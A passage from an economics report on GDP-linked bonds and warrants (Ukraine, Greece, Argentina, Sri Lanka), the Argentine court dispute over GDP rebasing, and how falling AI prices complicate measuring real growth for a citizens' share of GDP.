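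Countries hesitate to issue GDP-linked bonds first because the first issuer pays the highest premium and investors cannot spread their risk across countries until several have followed. Griffith-Jones and Hertova add that governments see no need for insurance in good times, when it would be cheapest, because a crisis seems unlikely before the next election. Countries in crisis do see the need, so GDP-linked payments have become associated with default.

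Supporters answer that the obstacles would shrink with use. Pension funds hold bonds for decades and care less about quick sales, and Kamstra and Shiller calculated that an ideal Canadian portfolio would hold 36% trills. A standard contract such as the London Term Sheet makes a new bond easier to price. If several governments issued the bonds together, none would have to go first, and fewer than ten countries would provide most of the benefit of spreading risk. Griffith-Jones and Hertova want development banks to start the market by making GDP-linked loans to many countries and reselling them as a bundle. Benford and colleagues argue that steadier debt makes default less likely, which would lower the interest on a government's other bonds.

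These replies are reasonable, but they have not persuaded finance ministries. Shiller took the idea to a US Treasury official under George W. Bush and then wrote to Larry Summers, a senior economic adviser to President Obama. In 2016, finance ministers of the G20 group of large economies asked for more analysis of GDP-linked bonds, according to IFR's *Support grows for GDP-linked sovereign bonds*.

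Most of these obstacles would not stop a government from giving its residents a share of GDP. Nobody has to buy the claim, so the government would not need to pay a novelty premium or build a market. A 10% share would give each American the equivalent of nearly 300 trills. But the government would forgo the money investors would have paid up front for those trills. If it sold trills instead, the payments from an AI boom would go to whoever had the savings to buy them.

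## Warrants that pay only when growth passes a threshold

No government has sold a trill, but Argentina, Greece and Ukraine have issued GDP warrants. Each did so while restructuring its debts, to compensate creditors who had accepted less than they were owed. Ukraine's warrants are the most instructive for an AI boom because the contract removed the limit on payments after 2025.

### What Ukraine promised

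Ukraine restructured its debt in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea and invaded the Donbas. Bondholders wrote off part of their claims and received warrants that, as the law firm Weil explains, gave them a chance to recoup the loss and share in the country's recovery. The warrants had no principal and paid no interest.

The exact terms are in Ukraine's Ministry of Finance's *Listing Prospectus*. Holders would receive a payment for any year from 2019 to 2038 in which real GDP grew by more than 3% and nominal GDP was above $125.4 billion. When Ukraine issued the warrants, its GDP was about $82 billion. The payment was a percentage of the previous year's GDP, restated in the current year's prices:

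Payment = last year's GDP at this year's prices × (15% × growth between 3% and 4% + 40% × growth above 4%)

At 15% growth, the first band pays 15% of one percentage point, or 0.15%, and the second pays 40% of eleven points, or 4.4%. The total is 4.55% of last year's GDP, or 3.96% of this year's, which is 15% larger.

| Real growth in the year | Payment, as a percentage of that year's GDP | Part of the year's extra output that goes to holders |
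|---|---|---|
| 3% | nothing | nothing |
| 4% | 0.14% | 4% |
| 6% | 0.90% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 26% |
| 15% | 4.0% | 30% |
| 30% | 8.1% | 35% |

For growth from 2019 to 2023, the contract capped each payment at 1% of GDP, so growth above about 6.3% would not have increased the payment. Ukraine was due to make those payments from 2021 to 2025, and afterwards the full percentages in the table applied. If taxes take 30% of output, growth of 15% brings in extra revenue worth 4.5% of the previous year's GDP, and without the cap the warrants would have cost slightly more.

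The payment rises gradually once growth passes 3%, but the GDP condition makes it jump from zero to the full amount at $125.4 billion. With growth of 15% and investors holding all the permitted warrants, Ukraine would have owed nothing if GDP was just under that level and about $5 billion if it was just over. That is more than the $3.2 billion combined face value of all the warrants it issued.

The contract also barred holders from challenging the GDP data or the method. It used the figures in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, which Ukraine supplied. If Ukraine rebased its GDP, it only had to make reasonable efforts to restate the previous year's figure on the same basis. These terms ruled out much of the kind of dispute that Argentina's holders took to court.

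### Claims on growth and claims on the level of output

Ukraine's warrants paid according to how fast GDP grew, whereas a share of GDP pays according to how large GDP is. Suppose output per person is $90,000, prices are stable and the population is constant. AI raises output by 15% in one year, and growth then returns to 3%. The table compares what each resident would receive under Ukraine's formula, without the cap, and under a 10% share of GDP.

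| Year | Growth | Output per person | Ukraine's formula | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | $90,000 | | $9,000 |
| 1 | 15% | $103,500 | $4,095 | $10,350 |
| 2 | 3% | $106,605 | nothing | $10,661 |
| 3 | 3% | $109,803 | nothing | $10,980 |
| 10 | 3% | $135,044 | nothing | $13,504 |

After the boom, output stays almost 12% higher than it would have been with steady 3% growth, but the growth claim never pays again. The share pays about $1,080 more in the first year than it would have without the boom, and about $1,400 more in the tenth. By the fourth year, these increases add up to more than the growth claim's single payment of $4,095. Someone who loses their job to AI in the first year may need support for the next ten years, but the growth claim pays them only once.

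The cost of a growth claim can also depend on how growth is spread across years. If output grows 6% in each of two years, Ukraine's formula costs about 1.8% of a year's GDP in total. If output grows 12% in the first year and not at all in the second, the formula costs 3%, even though output ends up almost the same.

The warrants also required payment after only a partial recovery, as a growth trigger would have done in the United States in 1934. Ukraine's economy shrank by nearly 30% in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and grew by 5.2% in 2023. That growth entitled holders to $643 million, although output was still about a quarter below its pre-war level. The $125.4 billion condition did not prevent this because it was a fixed sum in current dollars, not tied to pre-war output.

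The contract also set the payment date for 31 May of the second year after the growth. Ukraine therefore owed the payment for 2021, a year of peace in most of the country, in 2023. It deferred this payment, $70.5 million, until August 2024. Because of the lag in the contract, a payment for growth in a boom can come due during the next slump.

### How Ukraine retired its warrants

The original terms allowed Ukraine to buy back warrants only from willing sellers. Between 2019 and 2021 it bought back $604 million of them, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Completes GDP Warrant Swap After Holders Approve Restructuring Vote*.

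In 2022 Ukraine asked holders for the right to redeem the remaining warrants. The Ministry of Finance's *Announcement of Amendment to the Consent Solicitation* (2022) set a fee of $50 per $1,000 of warrants for holders who voted in favour. Interfax (2022) reported that the government also proposed lowering the cap on payments to 0.5% of GDP and extending it to 2027. According to the ministry in 2025, however, no cap applied after that year's payment date.

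In August 2024, Ukraine paid the fee, a total of $130.1 million. Campos and Dugar reported in *Ukraine paid $200 mln to holders of GDP warrants, ministry says* that this secured the right to redeem all the warrants at face value during the next three years. The warrants were then trading at about 61 cents on the dollar, up from 45 cents in January.

In June 2025 Ukraine missed the payment for 2023's growth, and in December it offered to exchange the warrants for ordinary bonds. Its finance minister, Serhii Marchenko, argued in the ministry's *Ukraine Announces Exchange Offer and Consent Solicitation for Existing GDP-Linked Securities* that a post-war rebound could otherwise cost billions of dollars needed for defence and reconstruction. The ministry estimated that payments between 2025 and 2041 could have reached $6 billion to $20 billion, depending on growth.

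Ukraine offered holders $1,340 of new bonds for each $1,000 of warrants, plus a cash payment of up to 7%. The bonds pay 4% interest at first, rising to 7.25% from August 2029, and Ukraine will repay 90% of the principal in 2030 and 2031, according to Ukrainian News.

A committee of holders that included the hedge funds Aurelius and VR Capital had negotiated for months. By December its remaining objections were to the documents. The financial terms did not change after the first offer, according to IntelliNews' *Ukraine secures investor support for final stage of GDP-warrant restructuring*. Interfax's *Ukraine, Ad Hoc Committee agree on GDP warrant restructuring terms* (2025) reports that the committee gave its support once Ukraine accepted a loss reinstatement clause. If the borrower defaults again, such clauses restore some of what creditors gave up.

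The exchange needed approval from 75% of holders to bind everyone, and 99.06% approved it, so Ukraine could cancel every warrant.

The $3.5 billion of new notes will cost roughly $4.4 billion by 2032, including interest. That is less than the ministry's lowest estimate for the warrants, but the ministry was arguing for the exchange and its estimates assumed fast growth. In any year with growth of 3% or less, the warrants would have cost nothing.

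Holders did well compared with the warrants' market price. The new notes had a face value about 8% higher than the $3.28 billion total of the warrants' face value ($2.64 billion) and the unpaid $643 million. The notes were worth less than their face value because Ukraine was only just emerging from default. Even so, an investor who bought warrants at 45 cents on the dollar in January 2024 received notes with a face value almost three times the purchase price.

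### Greece's warrants and Sri Lanka's bonds

Greece issued its warrants in 2012, with a face value of more than €62 billion and an expiry date in 2042. They paid only if nominal GDP was above a set level and real growth was above a baseline. The payment was 1.5 times the excess growth, applied to a face value that shrank each year, and was capped at 1% of that value. Growth two thirds of a percentage point above the baseline was enough to reach the cap, so the warrants would have paid no more in an AI boom than in a good ordinary year.

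The original Greek contract also let Greece force holders to sell their warrants after 1 January 2020, at the average market price over the previous 30 trading days. Greece used this clause in April 2025. Filenews' *Greece* (2025) reports that the warrants might otherwise have begun to pay within two years and could have cost up to €500 million by 2042.

Greece paid €252.28 for every 1,000 warrants. The notice from the bank Luminor (2025) shows that this was about 25 cents per €100 of face value, or roughly €157 million for the whole issue. Greek Reporter's *Greece Wins London Ruling on GDP-Linked Warrant Buyback* (2026) gives the price as 25 cents on the euro, which is a hundred times too high.

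Some investors objected that Greece had taken its prices from the Bank of Greece's electronic market, where nobody had traded the warrants since August 2019. Most of the quotes came from two Greek banks. The High Court in London ruled for Greece in May 2026. The judge in *Hellenic Republic v Wilmington* (Bright, 2026) held that the contract defined the market price as the average of the bid and ask prices quoted on that market, regardless of whether investors could have got more elsewhere.

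An expert witness also found that the price was not substantially below the prices at which the warrants had traded. The investors had declined to join the case as parties, so nobody challenged this evidence. At the time of the ruling, they could still appeal.

Sri Lanka issued macro-linked bonds in December 2024 as part of another restructuring. They are ordinary bonds whose payments will adjust once, in 2028, according to the country's average nominal GDP in dollars over 2025 to 2027, subject to a further condition. Deccan Herald describes them as the first such bonds in recent history that can adjust down as well as up.

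If GDP falls below $94 billion, Sri Lanka will owe up to $1.6 billion less in principal, according to Sri Lanka's Sunday Times. If GDP passes higher thresholds, the country will owe an extra $150 million to $270 million a year until 2038, according to IMF estimates reported in Daily FT's *IMF flags Sri Lanka macro-bond risks* (2025). The IMF warned that these payments would continue even if growth later slowed.

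Measuring GDP in dollars makes the exchange rate matter as much as output. If Sri Lanka's output is 30 trillion rupees and a dollar buys 300 rupees, its GDP is $100 billion. At 330 rupees, the same output is worth $91 billion, which is below the threshold for a reduction in principal.

The adjustment also depends on GDP in only three years, 2025 to 2027. If GDP were unusually high in those years, Sri Lanka would make higher payments for ten more years, but holders would receive nothing extra if an AI boom raised output by half in 2029.

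These bonds are still in force. Sri Lanka's Treasury listed four of them, worth $6.2 billion in total, at the end of June (*Details of Outstanding International Sovereign Bonds*, 2026). In early 2026 the Treasury Secretary said the country would meet the IMF's debt targets even if it passed the first threshold for higher payments.

### What investors charge for a growth claim

Investors value warrants at much less than their expected payments. Igan, Kim and Levy (2022), in *The Premia on State-Contingent Sovereign Debt Instruments*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), measured this discount for Argentina, Greece and Ukraine. For each month, they simulated many possible futures around published forecasts of growth, prices and exchange rates, applied the warrant's formula to each future, and averaged the payments.

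They then discounted those payments at a safe interest rate plus the extra return investors demanded for the risk of default. This usually gave a value well above the market price. The additional discount rate needed to lower that value to the market price is the premium for holding a warrant instead of an ordinary bond. Igan and colleagues measured the cost of trading separately, from the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices.

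| Warrants | Average premium over five years | First two years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 12.5 points | 9.4 points | 15.8 points |
| Greece | 4.25 points | −0.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Ukraine | 6.65 points | 6.1 points | 7.2 points |

Suppose a warrant is expected to pay $100 in ten years, and the government's ordinary bonds return 8% a year. The warrant is worth $46 today without a premium, but only $25 with Ukraine's premium of 6.65 percentage points. A government that issues warrants to win over its creditors therefore gives away much more than the creditors think they are getting.

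An earlier study of Argentina found that the premium fell by about six points in two years, which economists interpreted as a novelty premium wearing off. But over a longer period, the average premium was higher in the later years in all three countries, which contradicts that interpretation.

The premium also tended to be higher when the economy was doing well, although its correlation with industrial output was weak, at 0.14. By contrast, the extra return that investors demand for default risk rises in recessions, when default is most likely.

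Igan and colleagues explain both patterns by ambiguity: investors do not know the odds and fear that their forecasts are wrong. If a warrant pays only when growth is above 3%, investors who forecast 4% but worry that the forecast is one point too high fear that they will receive nothing. If they forecast a fall of 2% and worry about a fall of 3%, the warrant pays nothing either way, so the error doesn't matter. Fear of a bad forecast therefore lowers the price most in good times, when growth is near the threshold. Investors who trusted their odds would demand a much smaller premium, which would barely change over the business cycle.

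This explanation is plausible, but the study shows only that it could account for the pattern. The premium is whatever the simulations leave unexplained, so it also includes errors in the growth model and any fear that a government will manipulate its statistics. For Greece, it may include the risk that the government will buy the warrants back cheaply, since the method values payments through 2042.

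Nobody knows the odds of 15% growth from AI. If the explanation is right, a claim that pays only in such a boom would seem nearly worthless to cautious people until the boom began. Citizens who received one instead of a regular payment would have little reason to defend it in the meantime.

### Why governments buy growth claims back

A growth claim costs nothing for years and then requires a large payment, often when the government wants the money for other purposes. Greece bought out its warrants as the first payments approached, and Ukraine did so after its first large payment, when an economic rebound was expected. Argentina ended up in court instead. Sri Lanka's bonds limit how far payments can rise or fall, and its government has so far planned for the extra payments without trying to retire the bonds.

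Four countries are too few to establish a rule, and Ukraine was at war. But a government has the strongest reason to end an uncapped claim when the claim is about to pay the most, and that moment is easy to predict when payments jump at a threshold.

A citizens' dividend that paid only when AI pushed growth above a threshold would have the same weakness. At 15% growth, Ukraine's formula would cost about 4% of GDP in one year, and a legislature would have to find the money while also paying for the disruption. Ukraine's holders received more than face value because they had a contract and a vote on changing it. Greece's holders had agreed to a buyout clause and got a price close to the market's. Citizens would have no such protection, and the legislature could repeal the dividend. A cap or buyout rule written before the boom would at least establish how much citizens were owed.

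## Argentina's court case and the contract definition of GDP

Argentina issued GDP-linked securities in 2005 and 2010, before Greece or Ukraine did, and by 2023 it had paid holders about $10 billion. It withheld the payment for 2013 and has been in court over it since 2019. The case depended on a single clause, which covers what happens to the contract when statisticians change the base year of real GDP.

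### What Argentina promised

Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of debt in December 2001 and later offered its creditors new bonds on worse terms. *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023), the High Court judgment in London, traces the GDP-linked securities to a disagreement in the restructuring talks. The economy ministry expected long-run growth of 3% a year, while some creditors expected 4.5% or 5% and thought the country could afford to pay more. The securities were a compromise that would pay extra if the creditors turned out to be right.

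Argentina issued the securities in several currencies. The euro securities, which are governed by English law, have a total face value of €18.9 billion and run until 2035. Their contract includes a table setting out a path for real GDP, from 287 billion pesos in 2005 to 694 billion in 2034, at 1993 prices. Growth along this path slows from 4.26% in 2005 to 3.22% in 2013 and to 3% from 2015.

Argentina has to pay for a given year only if real GDP is above the path and grew faster than the path that year. Total payments over the life of the securities cannot exceed 48% of their face value. The first draft required only that GDP be above the path. Negotiators added the growth condition when they realised that Argentina might otherwise have to pay in years of weak growth.

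The payment for each euro of face value is

Payment = 5% × excess GDP × 0.015387, converted from pesos into euros

Excess GDP is the gap between actual GDP and the path, measured in billions of pesos at current prices. An excess of 100 billion pesos pays about 0.077 pesos per euro of face value. The payment amount therefore depends on nominal GDP, while the two GDP conditions use real GDP.

Under Ukraine's formula, the payment rises gradually once growth passes 3%. Argentina's payment jumps when growth passes its threshold, because it depends on the whole gap that has built up since 2005 between output and the path. By 2013, output was about 32% above the path, so passing the 3.22% growth threshold that year would have raised the payment from zero to about €1.3 billion on the euro securities alone.

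### How growth in 2013 fell below the threshold

When Argentina issued the securities, its statistics institute, INDEC, measured real GDP at 1993 prices. From 2011 the IMF pressed Argentina to switch to 2004 prices because it thought the outdated method overstated GDP. In February 2013 the IMF formally censured Argentina for inaccurate data. INDEC published its first GDP figures at 2004 prices on 27 March 2014.

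The economy grew by 2.93% in 2013 when measured at 2004 prices, and by about 4.9% at 1993 prices. The rates differ because the two series weight goods by the prices of different base years and use different sources and methods. The ministry had set money aside for a payment while preparing the 2014 budget, but after the change of base year it concluded that it owed nothing.

The 4.9% is an estimate, because INDEC stopped publishing GDP at 1993 prices after the third quarter of 2013. Michael Davies, the investors' expert on statistics, filled in the missing quarter from INDEC's monthly index of economic activity. Picken accepted the estimate because the same method had closely matched official GDP in earlier years. Argentina said it had destroyed the data needed to calculate an official figure.

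### Two readings of one clause

The disputed clause requires an adjustment to the path when the base year changes, because GDP at 2004 prices is not comparable with a path at 1993 prices. Each year's value on the path is multiplied by the ratio of real GDP "for such Reference Year" at the new prices to the same year's GDP at 1993 prices.

The investors thought this meant a new fraction every year. Argentina wanted a single fraction, taken from 2012, the last year with official figures in both series, and applied to every later year. To see the difference, suppose the path rises by 3%, and actual GDP rises by 5% at old prices but only 2.5% at new prices.

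| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path at old prices | 100 | 103 | 3% |
| Actual GDP at old prices | 120 | 126 | 5% |
| Actual GDP at new prices | 200 | 205 | 2.5% |
| Path at new prices, Argentina's reading (× 200/120 in both years) | 166.7 | 171.7 | 3% |
| Path at new prices, investors' reading (× 200/120, then × 205/126) | 166.7 | 167.6 | 0.5% |

Actual growth of 2.5% falls short of Argentina's 3% threshold but exceeds the investors' 0.5% threshold, so holders are paid only on the investors' reading. If the fraction is recalculated each year, switching to new prices affects the path and actual GDP equally, so GDP passes the test at new prices only if it would have passed at old prices. In 2013, actual growth was 2.93%, against a threshold of 3.22% on Argentina's reading and 1.26% on the investors'.

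### Why the investors won

Picken relied mainly on the words "each" and "such". Argentina's reading required an overlap year that the contract never mentions, and required "such Reference Year" to mean 2013 at one point in a sentence and 2012 at another. Eduardo Borensztein, Argentina's expert on these securities and a co-designer of the bond with growth-linked interest, acknowledged that the clause was unclear and that it did not help to identify an overlap year.

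Argentina also argued that the investors' reading made no economic sense because it tied payments until 2035 to what its lawyers called an "obsolete 1993 measure of GDP", the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Argentina warns of debt woes if US$1.5-billion award not reversed*. The country might have to pay in a year when the better measure showed a recession. Borensztein added that the ratio between the two series gives no information about tax revenue, which determines what a government can afford.

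Willem Buiter, the investors' expert, replied that if growth turns negative only because of a rebasing, the change is in the data rather than the economy. Picken found this persuasive. Buyers in 2005 knew the 1993 series but could not know what a later one would show, and a yearly fraction preserved their bargain through any number of rebasings. With a single fraction, one overlap year would affect the result in every year until the next rebasing.

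Argentina's fallback argument, from the economist Glenn Hubbard, was to take GDP from the 2004 series and adjust it for inflation back to 1993, which would leave the threshold at 3.22%. Picken called this argument "hopeless" because the method replaced the contract's words and would lack the price index it needed after a second rebasing.

The judge's reading of the contract is convincing, but Argentina had a better case on the economics. The ruling obliges INDEC to keep calculating GDP at 1993 prices for every year to 2034, when those prices will be 41 years old. Argentina's lawyers said no country had kept an old series going alongside its replacement, although experts on both sides agreed this was possible.

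### An award that Argentina has mostly not paid

Picken awarded 7.02 cents per euro of face value, or €643 million for the four investors who sued and about €1.33 billion for all holders. Interest runs at two percentage points above Euribor, a benchmark rate for lending between European banks.

To appeal, Argentina had to provide nearly €310 million as security, according to Stabroek News (2024). It lost in the Court of Appeal in June 2024, and that October the UK Supreme Court refused to hear the case, as Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) reported. The payments were meant for good years, but the one for growth in 2013 had come due eleven years later, in a slump. Argentina's lawyers warned that paying during a recession could endanger its other debts, and economists expected output to shrink by 3.5% in 2024.

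Holders have received only the €313.9 million security. *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), from the investors' law firm, Quinn Emanuel, put the unpaid amount at about €1.6 billion in March 2026. Holders have asked American courts to recognise the London judgment so they can look for assets to seize, and Argentina has pleaded sovereign immunity, according to La Voz de San Justo.

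In June 2026, Argentina completed settlements with the last holdouts from its old default. Maza (2026) reported in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* that the IMF had treated this as a step to take before talks on the London judgment resumed. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, then described the judgment as a legal problem that needed no financing. The analyst Sebastián Maril disagreed in Noticias y Protagonistas' *Sebastián Maril* (2026), because the judgment can no longer be appealed and the IMF now counts it as a debt.

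Investors who held securities under New York law have done much worse, although their securities had much the same formula as the euro ones. Six hedge funds sought more than $650 million for 2013, but a federal judge ruled against them in March 2024, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, Argentina's lawyers. They lost because they had not met conditions for suing, such as a written request to the trustee from holders of 25% of the securities. An appeals court upheld the decision, El Cronista reported. In January 2026 the funds sued again, saying they now met the conditions, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Hedge funds revive dispute over Argentina GDP-linked securities*.

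### The fight over the replacement series

Picken had also ordered Argentina to publish GDP at 1993 prices for 2014 onwards, using a method "as close as possible" to INDEC's old one. Argentina published such a series in 2024. The investors went back to court in March 2026, arguing in Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026) that the series breaks the order.

In the new series, GDP in 2013 is 429 billion pesos, compared with the court's figure of 491 billion. If INDEC's published figures for the first three quarters are right, the new total implies that fourth-quarter output was 48.6% lower than a year earlier, which did not happen. On the new series, Argentina owes nothing for any year from 2014 to 2024, because growth passes the test only in 2021 and 2022, and GDP is below the contract's path in both years. If the same growth rates are applied to the court's figure, GDP is above the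 path in 2017, 2021 and 2022. El Cronista reports that the investors want about €1.58 billion for those three years, including interest.

This is the investors' account, and the growth condition for 2017 depends partly on a private index from their own witness. They say Argentina defends the new series as the most accurate available, because the old one was thought to overstate growth, and has refused to hand over INDEC's working files. The 2013 mismatch is still hard to dismiss. It also shows that a lower starting level can cancel payments eight or nine years later, even if every growth rate in between is right.

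### Revision, rebasing and manipulation

Official GDP figures can change for legitimate reasons, because statisticians publish a first estimate from incomplete data and correct it as more arrives. INDEC, for example, released preliminary figures for 2013 in March 2014 and updated them in June and September. Argentina's contract handles these revisions by setting the calculation for 1 November of the following year.

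Rebasing changes the method as well as the data. Experts on both sides agreed that a rebased series is likely to be more accurate, and the IMF had demanded this rebasing. Yet under Argentina's reading of the contract, it eliminated a €1.33 billion payment. A contract therefore needs a rule for rebasing even if everyone trusts the statisticians.

The London case did not settle whether Argentina had manipulated its figures. The investors alleged that it had produced the March 2014 figures in bad faith, but Picken declined to rule on this because they had already won on the wording and the allegation against a state was so serious. When the final appeal failed, President Milei's officials blamed manipulation under an earlier government, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina*, but they had an obvious political reason to do so.

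### Would a government understate its own growth?

Economists call it moral hazard when someone can influence the event a contract depends on. Argentina's barrister thought it unrealistic that a state would understate growth to avoid a payment. Governments want to impress voters and lenders, and Buiter accepted that a country that wants to borrow has a reason to report GDP accurately. The IMF's complaint supports the barrister's argument, since the IMF thought Argentina had been overstating GDP while the securities were paying out.

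Picken answered that a government does not have to falsify anything to change the threshold. In early 2014, Argentina could have delayed the new series, published both series for 2013, published only the new one, or run the two in parallel for years. Under Argentina's reading of the clause, each choice could produce a different overlap year, and so a different threshold. Buiter conceded that delaying was a weak tool, because nobody knows in advance which year will be favourable. But a government that already has draft figures for the year in question has much of that information. Picken also doubted that voters would punish a low figure, since they "experience the real world economy and not the reported figure".

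The government's incentive to understate GDP depends on the payment formula. Under Argentina's formula, measured growth 0.3 points below the threshold cut the payment to zero. A 10% share of GDP has no such threshold, so understating GDP by 0.3% cuts the payment by only 0.3%. But the share is a much larger sum. In a $32 trillion economy, understating GDP by 1% would save the government $32 billion a year for as long as the error lasted.

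### Clauses that could have prevented the dispute

The London Term Sheet, the model contract for GDP-linked bonds, uses nominal GDP, so new base-year prices cannot change the payment, but new data sources and methods can. If such a revision raises measured GDP per person from $90,000 to $99,000, a 10% share rises from $9,000 to $9,900 even though output has not changed.

To prevent this, a law could multiply the 10% by 90/99, which gives 9.09%, and keep the new percentage until the next rebasing. This is Argentina's single fraction, and it suits a lifetime claim better than the investors' reading, under which statisticians might have to maintain a 70-year-old series. But the government can choose the overlap year. Picken thought a fixed fraction would make more sense as an average over several years, so a law could require the statistical office to publish both series for three years and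 use the average ratio.

Basing payments on first-published GDP figures gives everyone a final number on a known date. However, errors in those figures would not be corrected for that payment, and a government could publish a low first estimate and revise it after paying. If the claim is a share of GDP, the next year's payment would reflect the correction, so most of the loss would last one year. If payment instead depends on a growth trigger, one wrong estimate could permanently cancel a whole payment. Using first-published figures would not have helped Argentina's investors, because the first full-year figure for 2013 was already at 2004 prices.

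An independent calculation agent would have helped somewhat. Argentina's economy ministry did the calculations itself, and they bound holders unless the holders could show bad faith, wilful misconduct or a manifest error. An outside agent might have read the clause differently in 2014, but could not have calculated GDP at 1993 prices without INDEC's data. The agent would also need a right to the working files and a named substitute for missing figures, such as the monthly index that Picken accepted.

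The Term Sheet's penalty for poor data is early repayment. That is a strong threat for a bond, but warrants and citizens' claims have no principal to repay. A public claim would need a fallback payment for years when the figures are late or unreliable. Freezing the payment would reward delay. If output grew by 15%, a government that withheld the figures would pay $9,000 instead of $10,350. A fallback that rose with an outside forecast of nominal GDP would remove most of that reward.

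## Why real growth becomes ambiguous when AI changes prices and products

Argentina's two GDP series put real growth for 2013 at 2.93% and about 4.9%, and the choice between them determined whether it owed €1.33 billion. AI could open much wider gaps between measurements made in equally good faith, because it can make some products hundreds of times cheaper while others cost as much as before.

Suppose a country produces only haircuts and AI services, and the AI services become far cheaper while nothing happens to haircuts.

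| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | 50 × $1 = $50 | 50 × $1 = $50 |
| AI services | 50 × $1 = $50 | 50,000 × $0.002 = $100 |
| Nominal GDP | $100 | $150 |

Suppose nominal GDP rises by half between two years. To measure real growth, statisticians have to value both years' output at the same prices, but each year has its own set of prices.

### Three growth rates from the same sales

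At the old prices, the later output is worth $50,050, against $100 in the first year, so real output grows 500-fold. At the new prices, the later output is worth $150 and the first year's output would have been worth $50.10, so real output grows 3-fold. These are the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, respectively. The old-price index values each extra unit of AI services the same as a haircut, although a unit of AI services now sells for a fifth of a cent. The new-price index values AI services so low that the growth in their quantity adds little.

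The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international rules for national accounts, considers the same choice for price indexes and concludes that "neither formula can be judged superior to the other". The usual compromise is the Fisher index, which multiplies the two results and takes the square root. Here it gives √(500.5 × 2.99), or about 39-fold growth.

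Statisticians can narrow the range by chaining, or comparing each year only with the one before and multiplying the results. Suppose the change takes ten years, with the AI price falling 46% a year and the quantity almost doubling each year. Chained growth over the decade is then 93-fold at old prices, 34-fold at new prices and 56-fold on the Fisher index. On the Fisher index, real GDP grows by about 50% a year, while nominal GDP grows by 4%.

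The United Nations chapter recommends annual chaining because base-year prices become less relevant over time. Chaining works well when prices and quantities move steadily in one direction. If they swing back and forth, it can give worse results than a direct comparison, so a chip shortage that briefly raised AI prices could distort the chained figure. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses a chained Fisher index for American GDP. Even so, the same formula and the same sales give 56 with chaining and 39 with a direct comparison.

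### What the share and the price-indexed sum buy

A claim to 10% of nominal GDP pays $10 in the first year and $15 in the later one. The $15 buys 15 haircuts instead of 10, or 7,500 units of AI services instead of 10. Nobody has to choose a price index to calculate the payment, because a tenth of all spending always buys a tenth of everything on sale, which in the later year is 5 haircuts and 5,000 units of AI services.

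How much better off the recipient is depends on what they buy. Someone who wants only haircuts can buy 50% more, and someone who wants only AI services can buy 750 times as much. In 2025, the prices American consumers paid for services rose 3.5%, according to BEA's *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026), while the GDP deflator rose 2.8%, according to BEA's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)* (2026). Adjusting a share of nominal GDP by the deflator therefore overstates its gain in purchasing power for a household that spent most of its money on services.

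A price-indexed payment can shrink dramatically, and by how much depends on the index. The first year's basket of 50 haircuts and 50 units of AI services later costs $50.10 instead of $100. If the law follows that basket, the $10 payment falls to $5.01, which buys half as many haircuts as before. With a Fisher price index it falls to 39 cents, and with the later year's basket it falls to 3 cents. Price indexing protects a household that buys the same mixture of goods as the index. A pensioner who needs help with washing and dressing, and has little use for AI services, could become much poorer even if officials applied the formula correctly.

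### Better models and products with no earlier price

The example treats a unit of AI services as the same thing in both years. In practice, AI companies keep replacing their models with better ones, and statisticians have to decide how much of the price reflects the improvement.

Suppose a company replaces a $20 monthly subscription with one at the same price that does twice as much useful work. Under the common matched-models method, statisticians compare prices only for products on sale in both periods, so they usually record no price fall and no extra output. If they adjust for quality, they record that the price halved and output doubled. A standard way to adjust is hedonic regression, in which statisticians use data on many products to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory, and then use those estimates to value the improvement.

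Products with no predecessor are harder to measure. Suppose people who once paid a lawyer $200 to draft a letter now pay $1 for an AI service that drafts one. If statisticians treat it as the same letter, the price has fallen by 99.5% and output has not changed. If they treat the AI letter as a new product, they record $200 less legal work and $1 of AI service, so real output falls by $199. The United Nations' draft chapter *Digitalisation* describes a similar problem when passengers switch from taxis to cheaper ride-sharing apps. It notes that statisticians usually miss the saving, partly because they worry about quality differences they cannot observe.

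Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) cites a study by Jerry Hausman that found the American price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones.

### How fast AI prices are falling

Korinek and McKelvey built a price index for AI output at a fixed level of capability. They grouped models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracked the lowest price per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They combined the monthly price changes in a chained Fisher index, adding each new tier only from its second month to keep an expensive new model from raising the index when it appeared. The price per token fell about 97% a year, but answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective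 price fell about 94% a year.

Researchers estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by about 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while output adjusted for quality grew by almost 2,300%. They also calculated an "AI GDP", which treats the AI industry as a separate country.

| AI GDP of the United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each year's prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
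| Real, in 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |

The last figure is about as large as the American economy, although buyers and investors paid less than 1% of that amount. As in the haircut example, each unit of AI output is counted at far more than anyone now pays for it.

The 94% figure probably overstates the gain to users. It tracks the cheapest model in each tier, which many customers do not use, and a model that scores twice as well on a benchmark is not necessarily twice as useful. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. They also had little data on how companies divide their computing between training models and serving customers, so they assumed an equal split.

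The effect on total GDP is much smaller, because GDP counts only final products and businesses buy most AI services as inputs. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if all the improvement in AI had passed into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and do not think mismeasurement yet changes the headline figures materially.

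### A growth trigger in an ordinary year

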